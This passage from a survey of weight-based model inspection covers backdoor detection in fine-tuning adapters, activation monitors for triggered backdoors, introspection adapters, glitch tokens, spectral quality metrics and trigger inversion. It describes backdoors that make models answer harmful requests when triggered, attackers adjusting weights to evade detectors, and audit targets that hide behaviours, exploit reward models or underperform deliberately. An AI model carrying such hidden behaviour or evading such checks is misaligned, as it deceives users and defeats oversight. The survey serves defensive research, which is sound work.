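| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 / 19 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
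| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 / 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

MLP blocks are the parts of each layer that process every word separately, after attention. On the 7B model, the random seed affected the norms more than the poison did. Adapters trained with seed 1 scored between 5.73 and 6.00, and those with seed 42 between 6.23 and 6.42, whether or not they were poisoned. The perfect score on Llama is weak evidence, because an irrelevant statistic has a 1 in 10 chance of separating three adapters from three others, and Lelle tested 19 statistics.

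Differences in training recipe can therefore easily cause false alarms or missed backdoors. The threshold calibrated for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An inspector can read the rank from the adapter's files and recalibrate, but usually doesn't know the other training settings.

Even on the 1.5B model, the statistic may not measure the backdoor itself. The poisoned examples are injection attempts with the opposite label, so they partly contradict the clean data, and fitting them may take larger weight changes. Two adapters trained with 5 and 10 poisoned examples support this explanation. They scored 1.101 and 1.113, above all the clean adapters and above the averages for 15 and 20 poisoned examples, although their backdoors worked less than 2% of the time. A useful control would be a clean adapter trained with some harmless examples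 that are equally hard to fit.

Lelle concludes that the data are decisive evidence against a dominant singular direction, since measures of concentration scored only 0.52 to 0.64. This seems too strong, because the entropy of the updates in the MLP blocks was lower in poisoned adapters, as the idea of a dominant direction predicts, with an AUC of 0.92. Lelle's backdoor also may not need a new direction, because its trigger selects one of the two answers the adapter already gives, whereas "HACKED" is a new output unrelated to the adapter's task.

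### Attacks the detector hasn't seen

Sun and colleagues created a much larger collection of adapters, PADBench, with 13,300 clean and poisoned examples. Their detector, PEFTGuard, stacks the full products BA for the query and value matrices of every layer and feeds them into a neural network without summarising them first. For Llama 2 7B, the input has 64 × 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about a billion.

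PEFTGuard was 98% to 100% accurate on attacks it was trained on across the main tests, which covered film reviews, news articles, general questions and instructions. In one test, training on 100 adapters was enough to reach 97% accuracy.

PEFTGuard is less accurate on attacks it was not trained on. Sun and colleagues poisoned news classifiers with a rare word (RIPPLES), a fixed sentence (InsertSent), an unusual sentence structure (Syntactic) or a biblical style (StyleBkd). When they trained PEFTGuard on one attack and tested it on another, accuracy was between 50% and 64% in 11 of the 12 combinations. The AUC was between 0.66 and 0.99, so the scores still ranked the adapters fairly well, but the threshold was wrong. Training on three attacks and averaging the weights of three such classifiers raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%.

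Pitzalis and colleagues used the same collection to compare PEFTGuard, the five-statistic detector and their own Z-PEFT. Z-PEFT computes 16 statistics for each attention head (a part of an attention matrix that works independently) and combines them with logistic regression. The per-head statistics preserve information about where in the model the change occurs and reduce the training data from 3.3 terabytes to 164 megabytes. The table gives the AUC on each attack after training on the other three.

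| Attack left out | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Five statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| RIPPLES | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Syntactic | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| StyleBkd | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

The comparison puts the older detectors at a disadvantage. PEFTGuard was trained for 24 hours, almost three passes through the data. PADBench includes only the query and value updates, whereas Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used all four attention matrices and had chosen layer 21 for a different model. Still, the five statistics did badly even when the training and test adapters had the same attack, scoring 0.45 on RIPPLES and 0.41 on Syntactic. The 97% result from the original benchmark doesn't carry over to other adapters without new tuning.

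Z-PEFT also does poorly on some backdoors and adapter types that it hasn't seen. It scored 0.64 on one unseen instruction-following backdoor. After training on other LoRA variants, it scored 0.26 on AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank during training. PEFTGuard scored 0.00 in a similar test, which means that it rated every poisoned AdaLoRA adapter as less suspicious than every clean one. Both detectors had learned a pattern in ordinary LoRA that is reversed in AdaLoRA.

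An attacker can also alter a finished adapter to escape detection. Sun and colleagues let the attacker train a copy of PEFTGuard and adjust the adapter's weights to evade it. With the strongest version of one method, all the poisoned adapters got past the detector and accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at 97%, but the attack's success rate dropped from nearly 100% to 46%. Sun and colleagues regard this drop as evidence that PEFTGuard is robust, though many attackers would presumably accept a backdoor that works almost half the time.

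### Using the directions to monitor a model

Zhong and Raghunathan don't try to classify the model as clean or poisoned. They treat the top singular vectors of ΔW as candidates for behaviours that fine-tuning has added, and then check when the model uses them. The singular value decomposition writes the difference as

ΔW = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

For an activation a, the list of numbers that enters the layer, fine-tuning changes the layer's output by Σ σᵢ(vᵢ·a)uᵢ. Each vᵢ determines which inputs produce a change, and the corresponding uᵢ is the direction in which the output moves.

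1. Subtract the base model and compute the top 20 vectors uᵢ for two matrices in each layer, the ones that write the results of the attention and MLP blocks. This doesn't run the model.
2. Run the model on ordinary conversations and record, for each uᵢ, the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the model's activations. Flag any later input that falls outside this range, and widen the range to include it.

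Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. If uᵢ is (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 4) has a similarity of 1 with it and (4, −3) has a similarity of 0. If similarities in ordinary conversations had stayed between −0.2 and 0.3, the monitor would flag the first activation and ignore the second.

The false-positive rate should fall as the monitor processes more ordinary inputs. If n inputs arrive in random order, the latest has a 1/n chance of being the highest so far in a given direction and a 1/n chance of being the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs.

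Zhong and Raghunathan tested models that refuse harmful requests unless a trigger is present. In the table, a triggered input counts as detected if the monitor raised an alarm by the end of the model's answer.

| How the attacker fine-tuned the model | Triggered inputs flagged | False alarms on chats | False alarms on exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, five types of trigger | 67–100% | 0.20–0.42% | 0.20–0.39% |
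| All weights, three types of trigger | 56–99% | 0.97–1.04% | 0.16–0.30% |
| Reinforcement learning, one type of trigger | 99.8% | 0.70% | 0.26% |

Detection reached 100% for four of the five LoRA backdoors. The fifth had triggers such as "2024" and "OpenAI" that also occur in ordinary conversations, so the normal range already included them. These results cover the monitor's first encounter with a trigger. Each alarm widens the normal range, so the same trigger might not raise an alarm again.

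The same directions can help an auditor identify what a model learned in fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan collected the conversations with the most extreme similarities in three public chat models. For OLMo, many were about marketing strategies or prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and OLMo's published training data contained such material. This audit can only find behaviours that occur in the conversations, so it won't reveal a backdoor unless someone uses the trigger in one of them.

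An attacker can defeat the subtraction by shuffling the model's hidden dimensions so that its weights no longer line up with the base model's. Zhong and Raghunathan note that the difference between the two sets of weights would then be suspiciously large, so an inspector could at least detect the shuffling.

### Models that describe their own changes

Singular vectors don't come with labels, so researchers have also tried to get a description of the weight difference in words. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an extra adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about its own fine-tuning. They created many models Mᵢ with known changes, wrote a question qᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ for each, and trained one adapter D to minimise the average of

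−log p(yᵢ | qᵢ), computed by Mᵢ with D attached

The changes in Mᵢ stay fixed during this training. If D learns a general skill, attaching D to a new fine-tuned model should produce a true description of that model. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the same setup and calls D an introspection adapter.

In the main experiment, each of 4,760 adapters gave the model a hidden topic, such as basketball, that it brought up only after a secret trigger. Goel and colleagues trained D on all but 100 of these adapters, then applied it to the remaining 100 models and asked them what topic they had been trained on. On a scale from 1 to 5, the answers scored 4.76 on average, compared with 1.21 without D. The average was still 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character at a random place in the text, a kind of trigger not used in D's training.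 But a version of D trained to report hidden topics was useless for summarising news stories that a model had learned, and vice versa.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) got much broader results in *Introspection Adapters*, using a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and hundreds of training models with more varied behaviours. They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have a hidden behaviour and are trained not to admit it. An AI agent investigating these models identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the introspection adapter and 53% with the next best tool. The agent could make ten guesses per model, and one correct guess counted as a success.

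The reports are often incomplete. One test model had learned 52 habits that exploit flaws in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. With the adapter it reported 16 of them, up from 2 without it, but it never reported that it was trying to get high scores. The adapter can also produce false reports. It described deliberate underperformance in 33% of answers about two models that did this and 16% of answers about models that didn't. Shenoy and colleagues added a training stage that favours accurate reports over invented ones, but an auditor would still need to test for any reported behaviour.

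These methods run the fine-tuned model without giving it its weights as input, so the weight difference affects the answer only by changing the computation. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) instead gives the weights to a separate language model, which doesn't need to run the inspected network. A learned conversion turns each row of weights into the kind of input the language model normally receives for a word. The language model then answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether the network has dead neurons. It receives the full weights, so the method doesn't need a base model.

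Kabra and colleagues first checked whether a language model can use weights at all, by training it to predict a small network's outputs. When they had it compute a whole MLP block at once, its accuracy stuck at 45%. It had learned to predict from the block's input without using the weights, which also gives 45%. It reached 99% after they split the calculation into five steps and used ordinary code for the operations in between.

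For backdoor detection, they trained the language model on about 4,400 networks with deliberate but harmless oddities and no backdoors. It scored an AUC of 0.81 on four kinds of backdoor, with individual results from 0.74 to 0.89. A hand-made statistic scored 0.93 on the simplest kind but 0.45 on a much fainter version of it. On the simplest kind alone, the language model detected 94% of the poisoned networks and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean ones. These networks have only about 2,000 weights, and Kabra and colleagues estimate that feeding all of a network's weights to the language model becomes impractical beyond a few million weights.

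## Weight patterns whose meaning is known

The detectors so far mostly look for behaviour that researchers planted. Ordinary training also leaves patterns in the weights, and researchers can trace some of them to a cause or a function. Under-trained tokens are defects, while the distribution of a layer's singular values is at best a quality score. Finding an attention head that copies words, or one of the parts into which newer methods split a network, only reveals a function, which may or may not be harmless.

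### Under-trained tokens

Developers usually build a language model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into the tokens the model reads and writes, before they train the model. If a string is common in the tokenizer's training data but almost absent from the model's, the vocabulary contains a token that the model never learns to use. The best-known example of these "glitch tokens" is " SolidGoldMagikarp". They can make a model produce false or garbled text and may help people get around its safeguards.

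In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) look for these tokens in two matrices. The input embeddings have a row for each token the model can read, and the output embeddings have a row for each token it might write next. Some models have "tied" embeddings, meaning they use the same matrix for both.

If the matrices are separate, the test is the length of a token's input row. The row of a token that never occurs in the training text gets no updates from the data. Most developers use weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at each step. If the decay removes one part in 100,000 per step, a row with no other updates falls to 0.7% of its original length after 500,000 steps.

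If the embeddings are tied, the test uses direction instead. The output rows train like the final layer of an image classifier, so training only ever subtracts features from the row of a token that is never the correct answer. The rows of all such tokens therefore drift in roughly the same direction. Land and Bartolo average the rows of some tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, to get a reference u. They then compute the cosine distance of each row Eᵢ from it:

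Cᵢ = 1 − (Eᵢ·u) / (‖Eᵢ‖ ‖u‖)

Suppose two unused tokens have the rows (−2, 1) and (−4, 2), so u is (−3, 1.5). A token with the row (−6, 3) has a distance of 0 from u and is suspicious, while one with the row (1, 2) has a distance of 1. Row length would be a poor guide to which tokens are suspicious. In GPT-2, which has tied embeddings, many of the longest rows belong to rare tokens, including glitch tokens, according to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026).

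Neither test runs the model, but the confirmation does. Land and Bartolo took the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary and gave the model repetitive prompts that would make it very likely to output an ordinary token. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% on all the prompts. They tested 24 models, including these:

| Model | Vocabulary | Candidates tested | Confirmed |
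|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 (7%) |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 (20%) |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 (1%) |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 (18%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 (3%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 (22%) |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 (83%) |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 (16%) |

The 2% cut-off only decides which tokens to test, so the low percentages are not false-alarm rates in the usual sense. To find out how many under-trained tokens the cut-off misses, Land and Bartolo prompted OLMo with all 49,575 testable tokens. This confirmed 191, about 175 of which were in the top 2%. OLMo's developers also supplied counts of how often each token occurs in the training data, and the indicators closely tracked these counts for both common and rare tokens.

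The table also supports the explanation that bad tokens come from a mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's. GPT-NeoX and OLMo use the same tokenizer, but GPT-NeoX was trained on the same dataset as the tokenizer and has far fewer bad tokens. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer with different training data and has about three times as many bad tokens as GPT-2 XL. Sometimes the cause is a single file, as with several Swiss German tokens in StarCoder2's vocabulary that come from one list of solutions to a word game.

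This is the closest match to a lint rule, a simple check that flags a known bad pattern in source code. It reports a location (the token), a likely cause and a consequence that the user can confirm with a prompt. Developers can also act on the result. Land and Bartolo converted each Gemma token to text and back, which requires only the tokenizer. They found tokens that no input text could produce, much like dead code, and the Gemma team released a fix.

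The rule depends on how the developers trained the model. The first version of OLMo was trained without weight decay, so short input rows were an unreliable sign, and Land and Bartolo had to use the output embeddings. The prompt test can also be wrong. Jamba's start-of-text token fails it badly, even though the token's weights show that it occurred in training, because the model receives this token as input but never has to output it.

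Later detectors rely more on running the model. According to *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025), GlitchHunter looks for clusters in the embeddings and then tests them, GlitchProber examines attention patterns and intermediate layers, and GlitchMiner searches for tokens that make the model's predictions most uncertain. Tokenizer designers have also adopted the weight test. *MUTANT* (2025) took unused dummy tokens as the reference and found far fewer glitch tokens with its new tokenizer than with a standard one.

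The output embeddings may also contain the opposite pattern. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) computed the singular vectors of Qwen2.5-1.5B's output embeddings and found groups of ethically concerning words in directions with large singular values. The paper attributes this to the words being too common in the training data. That would be a problem with the data, but whether it is a defect in the model depends on what the model does with the words.

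### Heavy tails and layer quality

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed using a layer's singular values to judge how well the layer has trained. WeightWatcher, an open-source tool based on their theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation, needs no data and does not run the network.

The tool uses the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW, which are the squares of W's singular values. In a large random matrix these fall within a limited range. Training makes some of them much larger, and the distribution develops a tail, which WeightWatcher fits with a power law:

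density of λ ∝ λ^−α, for λ above some λ_min

The exponent α describes how quickly the tail thins out. The usual estimate from the n eigenvalues in the tail is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min)

For the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8, with λ_min = 1, the logarithms add up to 4.16 and α is about 1.96. For 1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, the logarithms add up to 0.99 and α is about 5.0. A small α therefore means a heavy tail, with a few very strong directions. The value of α depends on where the tail starts, which the software chooses automatically.

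*Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) reports fits for nearly 10,000 weight matrices from more than 50 published architectures. Between 70% and 80% had an α between 2 and 4, and another 10% to 20% were below 2. Users generally read an α below 2 as a sign of overfitting and a high α as a sign of too little training, but they disagree about the threshold for a high α. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) uses 4, while many others use 6.

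The evidence that these numbers predict quality comes from comparing them with test accuracies. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, examined hundreds of published models. They found that the size of the weights correlates well with accuracy among well-trained models but often fails to separate these from poorly trained ones. They expected the power-law exponents to help with that separation. One of their measures, the weighted α, is α·log λ_max averaged over the layers. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, which Mahoney co-wrote, report that such measures predicted accuracy well in comparisons within a group of related models.

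*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) argues that the relationship is spurious. Its first objection is that norms and the weighted α can take very different values in networks that behave identically. In a network that computes W₂·ReLU(W₁x), for example, doubling W₁ and halving W₂ leaves the output unchanged, but it multiplies every eigenvalue of the first layer by 4 and divides every eigenvalue of the second by 4. Averaging the logarithm of a norm over the layers removes this problem, because the rise in one layer cancels the fall in the other, although the paper claims that averaging does not help. The objection does not apply to the exponent α itself, which depends only on ratios of eigenvalues.

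To test α, they trained 100 small networks on MNIST. Average accuracy was 96.8%, and the average α of every layer was between 3.8 and 4.8, as the theory predicts. They then took one layer at a time and either reset its weights to their values from before training or replaced them with random ones. With some layers, called "robust", the network works almost as well after the change, yet in many of these cases α moved far outside the range from 2 to 6. In other cases, accuracy collapsed while α stayed at about 5. They also randomly initialized a single layer 10,000 times, and a small share of these versions had a "good" α without any training. Mason-Williams and colleagues report similar failures in ResNet34, a vision transformer and several language models.

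In the first of these results, the high α is accurate, because a layer that still has its original random values is untrained. The error is to conclude that the whole model must be bad. The broken networks with a good α are a more serious problem, because an inspector would pass them.

Other recent results also count against using α as an absolute standard. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) compared ordinary transformers with DyT, a variant that replaces the usual normalisation. In one comparison, 92.2% of DyT's layers had an α below 6, against 63.6% for the ordinary model, yet DyT's loss on held-out text was 27.9% higher. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) found that the tail of one layer predicts almost perfectly how many training labels are wrong (R² = 0.984) when everything else stays the same, but the prediction failed when the training settings varied. An earlier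 theoretical study, *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022), concluded that heavy tails go with better generalisation only if the strong directions match real features of the data, and it is impossible to tell whether they do from the eigenvalues alone.

Wilson and colleagues meanwhile offer a statistical reason why the spectrum might predict quality. They derive a score from the final layer's weights, in which lower is better. With its one free setting at the optimum, the score equals a constant plus

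½ ln(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues)

This term is 0 for eigenvalues of 4 and 4, and 0.38 for eigenvalues of 1 and 16. A heavier tail is therefore not always better, and if trained spectra have the assumed form, there is an optimal heaviness. The score tracked test accuracy in published image models and in the Pythia and Qwen3.5 language models. The derivation assumes that the models being compared were trained on the same data.

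The exponents seem most useful to people who control the training. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes using WeightWatcher to compare successive checkpoints of a Polish language model. *One LR Doesn't Fit All* (2026) sets each layer's learning rate from its exponent and reports up to 1.5 times faster training. In these uses, the layers or checkpoints share most of their training history. Someone with a single downloaded model doesn't have that advantage, and an α of 7 in one layer may mean the layer is undertrained, the network doesn't need it, or the power law fits badly.

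### Attention heads that copy

An attention head carries information from earlier tokens to the current position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, split its work into two matrices. One determines which earlier tokens the head attends to. The other determines what effect a token has once the head attends to it:

M = W_U W_O W_V W_E

W_E converts tokens to internal features, W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices, and W_U converts features to scores for the next token. The entry of M in row i and column j is how much attending to token j raises the score of token i.

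With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, M has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarise it by its eigenvalues. These are meaningful here, unlike for a matrix between two hidden layers, because the rows and columns of M both correspond to tokens. A positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that some group of tokens raises its own scores. If most eigenvalues are positive, the head probably copies. A random matrix would have about as many negative ones. Three imaginary heads with a vocabulary of two tokens illustrate the test and its weakness:

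| Rows of M | Eigenvalues | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 3 and 1 | Each token raises its own score most |
| (0, 2) and (2, 0) | 2 and −2 | Each token raises only the other's score |
| (4, 3) and (−2, −1) | 2 and 1 | The second token lowers its own score |

The third head passes the test but doesn't really copy. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge such cases and treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying rather than proof. In a one-layer model, they found that 10 of the 12 heads copied, which agreed with their reading of the largest entries of M.

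Elhage and colleagues tested a more specific prediction on a two-layer model. Some of its heads had positive eigenvalues both in M and in the matrix that matches the current token to earlier ones. Such "induction heads" should find the previous occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. They gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that knowledge of language would not help, and the heads attended to the predicted positions.

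The formula for M assumes that the head's output goes straight to the final scores. The models had at most two layers and no MLP blocks, which normally hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters. The analysis also ignores layer normalisation. In a full-sized model, later layers can change or cancel what a head writes. Elhage and colleagues also saw similar heads in large models.

Reading the weight matrices of attention heads also revealed what Elhage and colleagues call a bug. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head computes where to attend and what to predict in two separate steps, so it can't raise the probability of "mind" only when it follows "in". The error follows from the architecture, and one can find it in the weights before seeing it in any output.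 Elhage and colleagues didn't measure how much it harms the model's performance.

### Splitting a network into parts

Researchers have to think of copying before they can test for it. Parameter decomposition instead tries to split all of a network's weights into parts and then find out what each part does. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, in which every part was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the memory needed by splitting each matrix into rank-one parts, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended that method to small transformers.

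Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a third version, VPD, to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each matrix as

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

As in a singular value decomposition, v_c determines which inputs activate part c and u_c determines what that part adds to the matrix's output, but the vectors need not be perpendicular. VPD can use more parts than the matrix has rows, and it selects the parts by their effect on the model's output.

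1. Run the model on ordinary text, and let a second network estimate how necessary each part is at each token, from 0 to 1.
2. Remove the unnecessary parts, wholly or partly, in random combinations and in combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible.
3. Adjust the parts and the estimates so that the output changes little while as few parts as possible count as necessary.

Parameter decomposition describes the weights but is not static analysis, since it needs a large amount of text and many runs of the model.

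VPD split 24 matrices into 38,912 parts. About 10,000 of these ended up in use, and an average of 205 were needed at any one token. Many have a recognisable role, such as responding to coordinating conjunctions or to the word "it". In one layer, a pair of parts makes several attention heads attend to recent tokens. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced that attention, while removing other parts of the same kind had little effect. An inspector examining one head at a time could easily miss a function spread over several.

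The number of parts in use also stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available by a factor of eight. This is encouraging because, if the parts were arbitrary, we would expect more of them to be used when more were available.

The description is still incomplete. The original model's loss was 2.71, and it rose to 2.84 with random removals and to about 3.0 with only the necessary parts. The original model had similar losses after 27% and about 10% of its training, respectively. The damage is much greater when a search selects harmful combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts to remove. After 160 search steps, these removals made the output unrecognizable.

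Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They found a part that is active at the start of emoticons such as ":)" and changed its u_c so that the model would write ":o" instead. The edit worked, but an adapter trained on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. They say they picked a favourable example.

Bushnaq and colleagues described VPD as "more-or-less ready" for large models in their announcement, which appeared on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026). The results in *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) give some reason to doubt this. Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three larger models, then asked a language model to pick which of five text examples did not belong to a given part. Guessing gives 20%. VPD scored 37% on GPT-2 small, 20% on Gemma-2-2B and 22% on Qwen-3-8B, while their own method, ASPD, scored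 68%, 62% and 57%. However, they were testing a competing method on single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed almost a whole model, so VPD might do better with more tuning.

ASPD ties each part to a feature of the network's activations, and learns from the output of the matrix instead of the output of the whole model. Cao and colleagues also applied it to all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had worked out how certain heads in that model identify the right name in a sentence. In an induction head, ASPD found one part that responds to names and another that responds to the tokens after names. Removing both parts from the weights suppressed the head's known attention pattern.

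Such tests can confirm what a part does, but not whether the model should do it. For example, a part that completes emoticons is a fault only if someone didn't want the model to complete them. Fine-tuning is a more natural place to look for faults because an inspector often knows what it was supposed to add. Both teams suggest decomposing the changes it makes, but neither has tried this yet.

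## How weight analysis compares with running the model

An inspector who can read a model's weights can usually run the model too. The main way to look for a backdoor by running the model is trigger inversion, a search for an input that activates the backdoor. This takes far longer than computing statistics of the weights, but if it succeeds, the inspector gets a candidate trigger to test as well as a score.

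### How trigger inversion works

For an image classifier, the inspector needs some clean pictures and tries each class t as the possible target. The search looks for a patch p and a mask m that make the model assign pictures of other classes to t, while covering as few pixels as possible. It starts from an arbitrary patch and uses backpropagation to reduce

average of L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p), t) over the pictures x, plus λ Σ m

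where f is the model, L is large if the model doesn't answer t, and λ sets the penalty on the size of the mask. A large enough patch can produce any class, so the inspector compares sizes. If nine classes of a ten-class model need patches of 150 to 220 pixels and the tenth needs only 12, the tenth is probably a backdoor's target.

Searching every class in full is slow. K-Arm, a detector that Reese and colleagues describe, works on one class at a time and favours classes whose patch is small or shrinking quickly. It also chooses partly at random so that it doesn't drop the right class too early. This approach cut scanning time by 62% to 99%. Other methods search for neurons that switch the model's answer, or search the model's internal features, which helps with triggers such as image filters that change the whole picture.

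Text is harder to search because there is nothing halfway between two words, so backpropagation can't move gradually from one to the other. DBS, another TrojAI detector, gets around this by feeding the model a weighted mixture of all the tokens in its vocabulary. Token i has an adjustable score sᵢ, and its weight in the mixture is

e^(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/T)

If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, a temperature T of 1 gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering T to 0.25 changes the weights to 0.98, 0.02 and 0.00, so the mixture is almost a single token. DBS lowers the temperature during the search, so it begins with broad mixtures and ends with actual tokens.

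Models that generate text have no short list of classes to try. BAIT, which won TrojAI's language-model rounds, searches for the attacker's chosen answer instead of the trigger. Suppose the backdoor makes the model write "Click here for more information". Training on this phrase makes the model unusually likely to complete it after "Click", even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word, follows the most probable continuations over a set of ordinary prompts, and flags the model if any continuation is nearly certain. On 125 language models, about half of them poisoned, it had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older search methods adapted to the task.

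### TrojAI's verdict

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when the inspector has a reference population, but performs much worse on large, complex models. They call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the contest, especially as the models grew.

The AUCs from individual rounds are more mixed. The last column shows the best result that Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion.

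| Round | Task | Weight statistics | Linear weight classifier | Listed under inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Malware detection II | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
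| 18 | Malware detection III | 0.72 | – | 0.71 |

Inversion was clearly better in round 13, where the models had more varied data and triggers, and clearly worse in round 11. The reinforcement-learning results don't really belong in the comparison, because their detector runs the model but, as Reese and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't explicitly look for a trigger. It measures how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs and gives these measurements to a trained classifier.

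The evidence for inversion therefore comes mostly from other rounds. In the eight rounds from June 2020 to September 2021, its best AUCs were between 0.91 and 0.95. In round 9 it scored 0.92, while the linear weight classifier averaged 0.77 on a different set of held-out models, even with extra training data. In round 19, which used language models, BAIT scored 1.00. The tasks and triggers changed along with model size, so these results don't isolate the effect of size.

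The backdoors in that round paired fixed trigger phrases with fixed answers, which suits BAIT, so the perfect score does not mean that the problem is solved for language models. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection computationally infeasible for today's largest language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

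Computing time is the other main difference. In round 10, each detector had 10 minutes per model. Existing inversion methods needed 50 hours on average, because an object-detection model considers many possible boxes in each picture. ODSCAN, an inversion method that quickly drops unpromising boxes, reduced this to a few hundred seconds. Computing the statistics of a small model's weights takes a few seconds at most.

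### Testing a candidate trigger

A weight-based detector typically outputs the probability that a model is poisoned, such as 85%. Reese and colleagues list this as a weakness because the score doesn't show what the backdoor does or prove that one exists. An inspector who runs the model can add a candidate trigger to new pictures and count how often the model's answer changes.

A successful search often finds something similar to the real trigger. The TrojAI evaluators searched for small patches on the round 11 traffic signs and examined those that worked on more than 80% of pictures in poisoned models. When the original class had a planted trigger, 73% of the patches changed the label in the same way as that trigger.

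The patch may still be hard for a person to interpret. In a 2024 competition, contestants recovered 16 triggers from a single image classifier, and 100 people tried to identify each one from eight options. The TrojAI evaluators' entry, FEUD, used an image generator to make the recovered triggers look more natural. From FEUD's images, 92% of people correctly identified the clownfish trigger and 85% identified the fork, but only 17% identified the strawberry and 5% identified the wood grain. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

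Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis to screen models and inversion to check the suspicious ones. This would save a lot of time, but a poisoned model that passed the screening would never undergo inversion.

### Data-free detection on 30,000 models

Most detectors have been tested on models that researchers trained for the purpose. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (USENIX Security, 2026) instead examines pre-trained models, using a benchmark of more than 30,000 models that covers common backdoor attacks. Existing data-free methods failed on most of the pre-trained models, which creates a false sense of security, according to the paper.

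The researchers improved existing methods but still found serious weaknesses. They then built a detector based on convergence speed, which is how quickly an iterative process settles on a result, and report that it outperforms the earlier methods. They conclude that backdoor detection still needs more work.

The study gives some reason for caution about the detection rates above 95% that some data-free detectors reached on their developers' own benchmarks. It isn't evidence for weight analysis over running the model, or the reverse, because some data-free methods run the model and others don't.

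In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) found that the accuracy of both trigger inversion and meta-classifiers depends heavily on how the attacker trained the backdoor.

### ToxScreen

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an inspector can recover backdoor triggers from language models under realistic conditions. The inspector has the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean version of the model, and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor. The benchmark contains about 800 poisoned models, based on six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their backdoors make the model answer harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, write in a very negative tone, or disparage a particular person. Each configuration also has a clean model, trained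 on the same data without the poisoned examples.

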